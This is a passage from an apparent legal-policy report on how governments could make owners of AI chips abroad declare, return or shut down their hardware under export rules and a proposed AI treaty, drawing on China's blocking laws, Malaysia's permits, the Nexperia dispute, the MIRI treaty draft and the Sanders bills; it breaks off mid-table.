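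The Chip Security Act would help a government find chips. As introduced in 2025, it would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips be able to verify their location before export. Exporters would also have had to tell the department promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or had been tampered with. In one proposed method, a chip answers a coded query from a server at a known location, and the delay in the reply limits how far away the chip can be.

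The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, opposes mandatory mechanisms of this kind as untested and possibly infeasible (SIA 2026). Even if they work, they would not cover chips already abroad unless the law required those chips to be updated. An owner could also hide a chip's location by disconnecting it from the network. But a cluster that stopped responding would at least give the home state a reason to question its owner, and an owner who had filed a false declaration would be easier to catch.

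### Forbidding movement and demanding return

None of these rules appears to require a foreign owner to send back lawfully acquired hardware. They mostly prohibit shipping, transferring or using chips without a licence, so an owner can usually comply by leaving the chips where they are. The regulations also forbid anyone to store, use or service an item they know was exported illegally, which puts pressure on holders of smuggled chips but not on a company that bought its H100s with a valid licence.

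The penalties have the same limitation. The government can fine or prosecute people within its reach. The November rule's main threat against foreign data centres is future export restrictions, and Commerce could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if a country tolerates evasion. Such threats would matter little to an owner that expected to lose all its chips anyway.

The United States has occasionally brought goods back when it could show that someone had broken its export rules. Iran's Mahan Air transferred an American-made Boeing 747 to a Venezuelan state cargo airline without US permission. The plane was in Argentina when a US court issued a warrant for its seizure. Argentina's courts agreed to hand it over, and it was flown to Florida in February 2024 despite Venezuela's protests. An export violation can therefore support physically recovering a foreign company's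 property, but the United States still needed Argentina to give up the plane.

Nuclear exports provide a better model for lawful owners. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires US civil nuclear cooperation agreements, except those with recognised nuclear-weapon states, to let the United States demand the return of nuclear material and equipment it supplied, and of certain nuclear material the partner produced with them. It can do so if the partner detonates a nuclear explosive device, or terminates or breaks its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

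The demand for return goes to the partner government, not to the power company that owns the reactor. That government has promised to allow the return and must use its own law to carry it out, so the home state does not have to enforce anything abroad. Under the agreement with India, which took effect in 2008, the two governments must first consult, and the state demanding the return must pay fair market value and the costs of removal before the material leaves.

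The United States does not appear to have used this right, so it is uncertain how a partner would respond to a demand. Chips would be easier to move than used reactor fuel, which is radioactive and needs special containers. But chips lose value quickly, so a host government could make the right almost worthless by prolonging consultations for three years. The rule on material produced with American equipment would also work poorly for chips, because a host state could return them and keep copies of every model it had trained on them.

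A chip agreement could copy the nuclear approach with a different trigger, such as a state's withdrawal from the treaty or refusal to admit inspectors. It could let the home state choose between return, destruction and shutdown under seal, since any of these would stop the cluster. The host state would probably want compensation and notice. The host's implementing statute would have to bind the data centre's owner.

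Without such an agreement, a government could use export licences to get owners' promises in advance, as the United States did with ships. The licence would require the supplier to put a return clause in its sales contracts. Congress should expressly authorise this, because an order to return goods does not fit easily under the powers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive, which cover exports, re-exports, transfers within a country and certain activities of US persons.

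A licence condition would also miss every sale that needs no licence. A German company buying chips for a data centre in Frankfurt, for example, usually wouldn't need one. Congress could include these sales by requiring the return clause in all export sales of covered chips.

The supplier could go further and lease the chips, keeping ownership. If a treaty deadline arrived, it would reclaim its own property under a private contract. Foreign courts would probably accept this more readily than a decree taking the chips from their owner, since English judges rejected the Cuban law in *Peer* but allowed the private claims in *Williams and Humbert*. A court might still treat the lease as a way of enforcing American public law, an objection close to the European Community's 1982 complaint about private contracts.

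Under either clause, buyers would pay less for the chips or ask for a refund set in advance. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that overly strict controls had already helped Chinese chipmakers gain customers. A return clause would give buyers another reason to consider those chipmakers. The supplier could soften this effect with a deposit that the buyer would get back, with interest, when it handed over the chips. The deposit would be held in the home state, where the government could protect it, and an owner who refused to surrender the cluster would forfeit the deposit without any action by a foreign court.

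## Host-state laws that block or compete with foreign orders, 2021–2026

A deposit or a return clause gives an owner a reason to surrender chips, but the law of the host state still decides whether the owner can do it. That law can conflict with a surrender order in four ways:

- **A ban on obeying.** The host state forbids the owner to comply with the foreign order. China first used general bans of this kind in May 2026.
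- **An export permit.** The chips cannot leave without permission. Malaysia announced a permit for American AI chips in July 2025.
- **A rival order.** The host state wants the hardware or the business for itself, as France did when it requisitioned Dresser France's services in 1982. The Dutch government gave the chipmaker Nexperia a comparable order in September 2025.
- **Other people's rights.** A lender may have a lien on the chips, a customer may have leased them, and users may have data on the servers.

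### China's bans on obeying foreign measures

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued the earliest of the country's current blocking rules, the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures*, in 2021. The ministry can issue a prohibition order telling Chinese citizens and organisations not to accept, carry out or observe a foreign measure. They have 30 days to report a measure that restricts them. They can apply for an exemption from the order, and the ministry normally decides within 30 days. It can warn or fine anyone who disobeys. A Chinese company that loses money because someone else obeyed the foreign measure can sue that person for compensation.

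These rules cover foreign measures that stop Chinese persons from doing normal business with a third country, as American sanctions on Iran do. An order to an American company's Chinese subsidiary to ship its H100s to Oregon is not obviously a measure of that kind. A subsidiary that rented the chips to customers in Vietnam would have a better argument that the rules applied.

MOFCOM issued its first prohibition order only on 2 May 2026, against US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading in Iranian oil. According to the law firm Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order also binds foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, regardless of their group's global policy.

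China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" that a foreign state takes against Chinese citizens or organisations. Injured parties can sue. The government can also deny visas to people who take part in such measures, freeze their property in China and bar others from dealing with them. Implementing regulations of March 2025 specify that this property includes company shares, intellectual property and money owed by customers. China could therefore freeze an American parent's shares in its Chinese subsidiary and any servers the parent owned there directly. A surrender duty that applied equally to every owner would be harder to call discriminatory than one with harsher terms for chips in non-party states.

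State Council Decree 835, which took effect in April 2026, would fit a surrender order much better because it has no third-country requirement. Under the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"*, the authorities consider whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an "appropriate connection" with the foreign state, and whether the measure harms China's interests or its citizens and organisations. Once they announce that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or assist with it. Chinese citizens and organisations can ask for permission to comply in special circumstances, but the text gives no such right to a foreign parent.

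China has used the decree mainly to stop the export of information. It first did so on 15 May 2026, against the European Union's subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. People's Daily Online's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reported the justice ministry's complaint that the EU had demanded excessive information held in China. The ministry made the same complaint in August about an investigation of the retailer JD.com, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026). Requiring a chip register with locations and serial numbers would be a similar demand, so China could obstruct a surrender duty at the declaration stage, before anyone applied to export the hardware.

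A subsidiary's local managers would be most exposed to the decree. If they defy a prohibition order, officials can fine them and restrict them from entering, staying in or leaving China. An American general manager in Shanghai who defied one to obey a US order might therefore be unable to go home. The law firm Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* notes that the decree creates no crimes of its own, but that serious conduct could lead to prosecution under existing law. China can also list foreigners who promote or take part in an improper measure as "malicious entities" and freeze their assets, and the penalties can extend to organisations they control.

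If China joined a chip treaty, that would remove much of this conflict. The 2021 rules expressly do not apply to extraterritorial measures "provided for in treaties or international agreements to which China is a party". The treaty would therefore have to say that parties may give orders to their companies' subsidiaries in other parties' territory, since a general promise to control chips might not be enough. Decree 835 has no equivalent exception. However, it refers to treaties as a way to settle overlapping claims, and it would be difficult to describe an order authorised by a treaty as a violation of international law. A drafter would do better to have China promise in the treaty not to use the decree, or the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, against other parties' surrender orders.

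### Permits to take chips out

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin would immediately require a permit. The US government had been pressing Malaysia to stop such chips from reaching China through Malaysia. The ministry relied on a provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's control list. Under that provision, anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that the goods will be misused must give at least 30 days' notice. The ministry said it was still considering whether to add the chips to the list.

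Malaysia aimed the permit requirement at smugglers, but the government could also use it to stop an American company from sending its own chips home. The announcement leaves some doubt about which chips need a permit. Most American-designed AI chips are not of "US origin" under US export rules, but Malaysian officials would probably read the term more broadly, since American-designed chips were the ones they were worried about.

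Malaysia's 30-day notice period would fit within the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for consolidation, if Malaysia then approved the shipment. It is longer than the draft's 14-day notice period for transfers, so the owner would need to notify Malaysia first.

Exporting without a required permit is a crime in Malaysia, punishable by heavy fines and prison terms, and prosecutors can charge a company's directors as well as the company. A director in Kuala Lumpur who followed head office's order to ship the servers without a permit would risk prosecution. He could still declare the chips and power them down, since the permit requirement covers only movement.

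Other governments have export permit rules that could have the same effect. Taiwan already required permits for strategic high-technology goods, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. The European Union controls exports of some powerful computers, but a general licence covers most shipments of listed goods to the United States, Japan and a few other close partners. A similar licence would be convenient for a chip treaty. Each party could issue one for shipments to declared facilities in the others, so owners would not have to wait for approval of each shipment. A host state that joined would also have to monitor clusters on its own territory, so many of those clusters would not need to be moved.

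China tried a more ambitious permit requirement in October 2025. It announced controls on its own exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. It also said that foreign companies would need Beijing's permission to re-export certain products from third countries if they contained Chinese inputs. O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) describes this as a restriction with extraterritorial effect. For some goods the threshold was Chinese material worth 0.1 per cent of the product's value, far lower than the 25 per cent the United States generally uses for American content. The rules may not have covered finished AI servers, but China could extend the same method to them.

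A home state collecting chips could then need a permit from the country that supplied their materials, though neither the chips nor their owner had ever been there. Even if the host state were a member, the supplying country would still have to join or grant the permit.

China suspended the October measures on 7 November 2025, before most of the re-export rule took effect, under the truce that also paused the US Affiliates Rule. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. China's separate pause of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States now runs until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The rare-earth controls of April 2025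 did not depend on the October package.

The October rule makes it harder for China to object in principle to foreign laws that follow goods abroad. In Decree 835 itself, China claims a right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China. But a government can make such claims and still block those of other governments, as the European Union and the United States both have.

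### Nexperia: Dutch orders and Chinese factories

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in very large numbers. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and has about 12,500 employees in Europe, Asia and the United States. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018 and holds it through Yuching, a company in Hong Kong. Nexperia also owns subsidiaries in China. The Netherlands was therefore the host state for Wingtech's investment and China for Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries, and both governments used their position as host.

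On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister gave Nexperia an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for emergencies. No government had used the law before, according to taz's *Konflikt um Chiphersteller Nexperia*. The minister said in a letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer) that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, had been moving production equipment, money and knowledge to his own foreign company outside the group. Wingtech said in a stock-exchange filing that October that the order barred Nexperia and its subsidiaries and offices worldwide for a year from changing their assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. The minister did not take ownership of Nexperia. He told parliament in a letter published in the Officiële Bekendmakingen that the order allowed and even required normal production and exports to continue.

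The next day, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes inside companies, suspended Zhang. European managers of Nexperia had complained to it of mismanagement. The court also transferred the voting rights of Nexperia's shares to a Dutch lawyer, Just Auto reported. Yuching kept one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and see information. The court said on the Dutch judiciary's website, Rechtspraak, that it had considered only the interests of Nexperia and its business and that the minister's order had played no part. The French judges in *Fruehauf* had reasoned similarly.

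China then blocked exports of chips from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Carmakers searched for substitutes, and Honda stopped some production. China lifted the ban after President Trump met President Xi at the end of October, and MOFCOM later said it had granted exemptions for chips with civilian uses. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November 2025, which the government called a show of goodwill. Nexperia still had to inform him of transfers, according to *Government intervention* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

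The court's measures stayed in place, and the company remained split. In October the Chinese subsidiaries had stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen. Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, and of opening unauthorised bank accounts. The Chinese side complained that headquarters had stopped sending wafers to its factory. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reported the court's finding that a conflict of interest "has been handled without due care", and that there were signs Zhang had changed the strategy under the threat of sanctions without consulting colleagues.

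In May 2026 Wingtech sued in Dongguan, China, for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) lists the defendants as Nexperia, its holding company, its equipment business ITEC and three executives, whom Wingtech accuses of helping to enforce the Dutch restrictions. Techzine's *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion* describes the claim as one against the Netherlands. Both governments said in July that they wanted to help the companies settle, but in late August Wingtech received a ruling that froze Nexperia's and ITEC's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about $318 million, until August 2029. Nexperia cannot sell or restructure those holdings without the court's consent.

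In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese companies in Amsterdam for $2 billion in damages, alleging that they had built a separate supply chain. Wingtech denies the allegation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court's appointees are now looking for investors. They deny planning to break up the company, although Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials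 to sound out investors* (2026).

### What ownership was worth

Nexperia owned all the shares in three of the five Chinese companies and 99 per cent of a fourth, and its sister company ITEC owned all of the fifth. Under any control test, they were its subsidiaries. Yet Nexperia says it has had no control over them for more than a year. Local managers had the factory, the staff and the bank accounts. Cutting off their wafer supply did not make them comply, because the Chinese business began to qualify Chinese suppliers. A data centre would be even less exposed to such pressure, since installed chips need electricity and repairs but no regular deliveries from the parent.

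The Nexperia case overstates the problem for an ordinary subsidiary. Nexperia's Chinese managers could side with Wingtech, the group's ultimate parent, against a Dutch management that a court had installed. Managers of an American company's wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary would have no other owner to side with. If they defied the parent, it could dismiss them, and they would probably need a local court or ministry to protect their jobs. Nexperia is a closer guide to a company based in a treaty party with an ultimate parent in a non-party state, or to a joint venture with a strong local partner.

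A parent company might keep more control over chips than over factories if it alone held the passwords and keys needed to run the servers. It could then switch off the cluster from home even if the local managers refused. The company would have to set up this arrangement before a dispute began. Engineers with physical access might still find a way to restart the machines, and the host state could forbid the shutdown.

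Directors can face personal claims whichever side they take. Wingtech's suit named Nexperia's chief legal officer, chief operating officer and interim chief executive, and the Dutch court removed the previous chief executive. In a chip case, a director who obeyed the home state might be sued for damages in the host state, while one who resisted might lose his job and face prosecution at home. An American defence of foreign state compulsion could reduce the risk at home, but it would not affect a Chinese damages claim.

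A host state that joined the treaty could still requisition a cluster without breaching it, as long as it kept the chips in a declared and monitored facility. The home state's order would have achieved its purpose even though the company had lost the hardware. The treaty should therefore require the home state to treat its order as satisfied once the chips are under monitoring, so that the owner is not punished for failing to deliver chips the host state has taken. The companies would still disagree about compensation and about who could use the computing power. A host state outside the treaty could requisition the same cluster and run it at full capacity.

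### Lenders, customers and data

Private claims can block a surrender even where both governments want it. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 using Nvidia chips as part of the collateral, and other data-centre operators have since borrowed similarly. Borrowers normally may not give away chips pledged this way. If a subsidiary sent them abroad, the lender could demand early repayment or ask a local court to stop the shipment. Courts generally decide whose claim comes first under the law of the place where the chips are.

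Monitoring chips in place harms lenders less than removing them, since the lender can still find the chips, but a cluster barred from training large models could be worth far less as security. Britain's Exchange Control Act dealt with a similar problem by letting the Treasury take gold free of any mortgage. A chip statute could let the government take chips at home on the same terms and move the lender's claim to the compensation money, but it could not do so abroad without the host state's help.

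Customers who have leased the chips are in a similar position. The Dutch court in *Sensor* held that an American embargo did not excuse a breach of contract, and a surrender order from a non-party state probably would not either.

Data-transfer laws are a more manageable problem. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court or agency's order to transfer personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, although a company may have other legal grounds for a transfer. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, and in serious cases the responsible managers can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. But a surrender duty covers processors, so the operator could let customers copy their files, remove the storage drives and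 wipe any remaining data before the chips left. The statute should allow time for this and should not require customer records in the declaration unless they are necessary.

The directors' main risk here is being sued over the company's debts and contracts. In English law, for example, directors must consider creditors' interests once insolvency is probable, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *BTI v Sequana* (2022). Handing over a data-centre company's only valuable assets without payment could easily make insolvency probable. A subsidiary's board would therefore have good reason to ask for compensation, or at least a promise from the parent to cover the subsidiary's debts, before voting to surrender anything.

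Joining the treaty would not by itself remove these private claims. The host state's implementing statute would have to specify what happens to a lien, excuse the operator for leases it can no longer honour, and protect directors who obey another member state's order.

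## Covered persons in AI treaty drafts and bills, 2023–2026

Since 2023, proposals for AI treaties have moved from limiting what developers may train to controlling where the chips are. Ownership matters more under the newer proposals because a limit on training binds whoever starts the run, while a hardware duty must fall on someone who can declare the chips, admit inspectors and sign the shipping papers. The drafts and bills published so far rarely identify that person when the chips are abroad.

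*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, takes the earlier approach. Its main provision bans developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. A company could obey the cap and keep all its chips, at home or abroad, so a state would not need to know who owned them. But the state would have to detect a forbidden run on hardware that nobody had counted.

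MIRI's proposals, which exist in two closely related versions, keep a cap on training and add a duty to consolidate chips. Scher and colleagues base their version on a coalition led by the United States and China. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and gives the supervisory role to a new International Superintelligence Agency. The book version's drafters warn that they are not well versed in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses. That warning matters when interpreting "jurisdiction", which the draft uses throughout without defining it.

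### What "within their jurisdiction" covers

Article I of the book version requires parties to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Since "borders" already covers territory, "jurisdictions" presumably reaches further, for example to ships and military bases abroad, or perhaps to nationals in other countries. Article V, on chips, omits "borders" and requires each party to ensure that all covered clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared and monitored facilities.

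On a narrow reading, Article V covers clusters on a party's territory and in places it controls. On a wide reading, it covers every cluster the party has authority to make law about, including its citizens' servers abroad. The wide reading would give two states the same duty. If an American company's branch ran a cluster in Japan, both the American and Japanese governments would have to register it, and the agency would receive the same serial numbers twice.

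The rest of the text supports the narrow reading. Article V calls the process "domestic" consolidation and lets agency staff accompany domestic authorities during transfers. The state where a site is located must grant access within 24 hours for a surprise inspection. These provisions depend on the state responsible for a cluster being able to send its own officials to it.

Article IV, on training, uses "jurisdiction" differently. It forbids each party to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the cap, so the term there applies to the company, not the hardware. Suppose a Texas company uses its branch in a non-party state for a training run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, three times the limit. The company is an American entity, so the United States would probably have to stop the run, but on the narrow reading of Article V it would not have to do anything about the chips.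 If a subsidiary formed in the non-party state did the training, it is unclear whether either article would apply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this confusion by using separate clauses for territory and for nationals abroad. A chip treaty could do the same in two sentences. The first would make each party responsible for clusters on its territory, whoever owns them. The second would specify which of its nationals and companies each party must bind in non-party states.

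The book version also leaves readers largely to infer that parties would need a statute to implement its chip provisions. Article IX expressly requires parties to enact penalties for domestic researchers who conduct forbidden research, but Article V has no equivalent sentence for chips.

### Clusters in a host state that has joined

Because Article V lets a large data centre stay where it is under private ownership, the host state's declaration can satisfy the duty. If an American company's subsidiary runs 25,000 H100s in Osaka and Japan has joined, Japan can enter the site in its register and admit the monitors. The chips are then in a declared facility, so the United States has no reason to order the subsidiary to do anything.

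The operator would still lose some control. The agency could place cameras and inspectors on site, measure power use, and require the operator to declare its workloads, some of which the agency could rerun elsewhere to check the declarations. It could also restrict the connections between chips or the speed of the chips. If the agency could not confirm this way that the operator was obeying the limits, the hardware would have to be switched off. In each case the operator would answer to Japanese law, which the Japanese police can enforce.

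The duty is harder to assign when companies share a building. The book version counts chips in the same place as one cluster and does not mention who owns them. One of its examples is three servers in a single building, each with eight H100s. If three unrelated companies each rented a rack there for one of those servers, together they would have 24 H100s, above the threshold of 16, though none of them would own a covered cluster. The building's operator may be the only one who knows what all three companies have. An implementing statute should therefore place the duty to declare on the building's operator as well as on the chips' owners.

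The agency's Director-General can also change the size of a covered cluster immediately when waiting would pose a security risk. The change holds for thirty days, after which the Executive Council must approve it. An owner of 12 H100s could therefore become a covered person overnight. A statute that fixed the number at 16 would then be out of date, while one that adopted every change automatically would let a foreign official widen a domestic offence. A national regulator could instead adopt each change by emergency rule and give newly covered owners a short period to declare their chips before any penalty applied.

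### Hardware in non-party states

Under Article I of the book version, only parties may "own or operate AI chips" that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Since the parties are states, the article must also be meant to allow private owners whom those states supervise. It is unclear whether an American company's subsidiary in a non-party state may own or operate such chips. A party supervises the parent, but the subsidiary and its building are under the law of a state that should be denied such chips under the same article.

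If the United States told the parent company to end the arrangement, the parent would have four options, but the draft or the host state would obstruct most of them.

- It could have the subsidiary sell the chips locally. Article VI tells parties to presume against any sale to "entities outside a Party State", so the agency would normally refuse.
- It could bring the chips to a party's territory. The host state might refuse an export licence.
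- It could destroy them. Article V forbids parties to destroy AI chips without the agency's oversight, and the agency has no right to enter a non-party state.
- It could switch them off. The parent may be able to do this remotely, but nobody could verify that they stayed off.

The transfer rules, which are meant to stop chips from disappearing, could also delay their return from non-party states. They require 14 days' notice and bar any transfer the agency has no opportunity to observe, but a shipment out of a non-party state has no sending party to help with the arrangements. The receiving state could give notice on its own, and the agency could observe from the port of arrival, but the text should provide for this expressly.

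Under Article X, parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI activity in non-party countries. The article would also entitle employees, contractors and suppliers who report concealed chips or undeclared data centres to protection against retaliation, and would require parties to offer asylum to them and their families. An engineer at a subsidiary in a non-party state could therefore report its cluster and leave. That report might give the home state more information than the parent company's own declaration, but it would not move any hardware.

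Article XII authorises states to act in cases that remain dangerous. They should normally begin with sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they could seize, sabotage or attack clusters. Action requires credible evidence of activity aimed at superintelligence. The definitions treat any unauthorised training run above the limits as having that aim, so one such run on a subsidiary's chips might be enough.

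The draft bases these powers on self-defence. Many international lawyers would dispute that a training run counts as an armed attack, and a non-party state has not agreed to the rule. A surrender duty that worked on private owners would at least give governments something to try before sanctions.

Scher and colleagues expect the gap to be small because they think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions on holdouts. That may be right if both powers are firmly committed. But chip owners choose where to build, and even one state outside the treaty could leave a large gap if it had cheap electricity and wanted the business.

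In the book version, the Executive Council could require "relinquishment of AI hardware" if it found that a party had violated the treaty. This is a remedy against a state for its own breach, so it would not affect ordinary owners in compliant countries.

### The data-centre moratorium bill

Two American bills from 2026, both sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders, come closer to binding private owners. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in March as S. 4214, would stop "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers". The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws on the safety of AI products, on sharing the economic gains with workers and on the effects of data centres, and had expressly ended it.

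Under the bill, a data centre's equipment must stand on one site or on connected sites, and a single entity or companies under common control must own or operate it. The site must also either be used for AI at scale or have a capacity above 20 megawatts together with high-powered racks or liquid cooling. Because the bill treats companies under common control as one, an owner cannot avoid the definition by dividing a site among subsidiaries. In the building with three unrelated tenants, the bill would not count the tenants' servers together, whereas the MIRI definition would.

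This control test determines how large a site is and does not extend the moratorium to subsidiaries abroad. The main sentence does not mention location, and under the presumption against extraterritoriality a US court would almost certainly limit it to the United States. It provides that construction "may not commence or proceed" without naming a covered person, so it is unclear whether the landowner, the builder, the data-centre company or its parent is responsible. The bill sets no penalty, although the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

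The Secretary would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including its energy and water use and "all financial vehicles involved in the operation". Details of the financial vehicles would help a government trace a cluster's ultimate owner. But the list does not include chip counts, types or serial numbers, so the reports could not serve as the register that a treaty would require.

The bill reaches abroad through its export section. The Commerce Department would have to prohibit the export and re-export of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those Congress would have to pass. Those laws include requirements for union jobs with strong labour standards, a ban on government subsidies and a local right to reject data centres. Few countries, if any, have all of these laws, so the prohibition would cover most of the world. It would also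 cover transfers within a country that lacks them, meaning changes in who uses the hardware or for what purpose.

That last rule could obstruct a chip treaty. Suppose Malaysia has joined the treaty, and an American company's Malaysian subsidiary has 200 H100s in a small building. The subsidiary could comply most simply by moving them to another company's larger, declared facility near Kuala Lumpur. But the Commerce Department would have to prohibit the move if Malaysia had not also adopted comparable labour and subsidy laws. The subsidiary could then only ship the chips back to the United States, which would not be a re-export but is a longer and more disputed route. If Congress passed a moratorium before a treaty, the moratorium would need an exception for transfers to declared facilities.

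S. 4214 does not require anyone to declare or hand over chips. An owner with a working cluster could keep and run it throughout the moratorium.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a broader bill. In the sponsors' words, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). The bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which the sponsors' summary defines as those trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Companies that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

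The definition of superintelligence determines who is covered, and the sponsors have described it in two ways. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Orlando Advocate text includes only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The first wording would cover many more companies. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is correct, an ordinary business that deployed a current model could be a covered person, a problem similar to the one in *Bond*.

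The sponsors' summary and press release do not list a duty to declare or hand over hardware. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the nearest provisions, under which the new department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, and assets associated with a violation could be forfeited. A company might therefore lose its chips for using them to train a forbidden model, but not for merely owning them.

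The phrase "no person or entity" probably would not extend the ban abroad by itself, since the Supreme Court has held that the word "any" does not give a statute foreign reach. The sponsors seem to have intended to address foreign development by other means. According to their summary, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The penalties might still have some effect overseas, because they cover anyone who attempts to "circumvent" the pause. An executive in California who told an Irish subsidiary to do the training instead would be acting in the United States.

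Under those penalties, individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison, and entities would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Against a parent company, that threat would be far stronger than a fine, but it might be too severe to use. Dissolving a large company over one undeclared cluster would harm its employees, customers and creditors, and might leave the foreign subsidiary without an owner the United States could give orders to.

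The charter is a more useful idea for a surrender statute because Congress could make a promise to surrender chips a condition of the charter, as it could with the export privileges in the OVERWATCH Act. The condition would depend on access to the American market, so it could also apply to foreign companies. Developers would accept it more readily than owners who only rent out hardware, since those owners would not need a charter.

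The bill would not implement the MIRI draft as it stands, because the draft bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would violate the treaty but fall outside the bill's pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of several leading AI companies support it.

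### Where the chips are and who owns them

Public data only partly show how many chips each of these rules would cover. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 large systems. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent of that performance, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, by the paper's own estimate.

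In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford found that cloud companies rented out AI chips from sites in only about 30 countries, and estimated that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of those sites. The researchers counted sites rather than chips, and left out clusters that companies keep for their own use. The figures are also more than a year old, and companies have built a great deal since then.

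The two sources support different conclusions about the value of a territorial rule. If three-quarters of the computing power is in the United States, an American statute limited to home territory would cover most of it. But in a typical host country, a foreign company runs most of the AI capacity that local businesses can rent. An American or Chinese order to subsidiaries would affect much of that supply, so the host government would have a strong reason to resist.

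Neither source shows whether a site belongs to a branch, a subsidiary, a joint venture or a landlord. Companies know who owns the sites they use but seldom publish it. Before imposing any surrender duty, a government could require domestic companies to report the legal owner of each cluster their group uses. The answers would show how much of this hardware the duty could reach only through a control test.

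### A fleet of 100,000 chips

A hypothetical company shows how far the rules differ. It is incorporated in the United States and uses chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. It owns 50,000 of these at home and 10,000 through a foreign branch. A wholly owned foreign subsidiary holds 25,000, and a foreign joint venture in which the company has a 40 per cent stake holds 10,000. The company rents the remaining 5,000 abroad from a foreign owner.

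| Rule in the statute | Chips covered | Whom the United States could compel |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on US territory | 50,000 | The company and its data-centre staff, with officials able to enter |
| Chips owned by US-incorporated companies | 60,000 | The company, which owns the branch's chips |
| Chips of majority-owned companies as well | 85,000 | The parent, and the subsidiary if it has assets in the United States |
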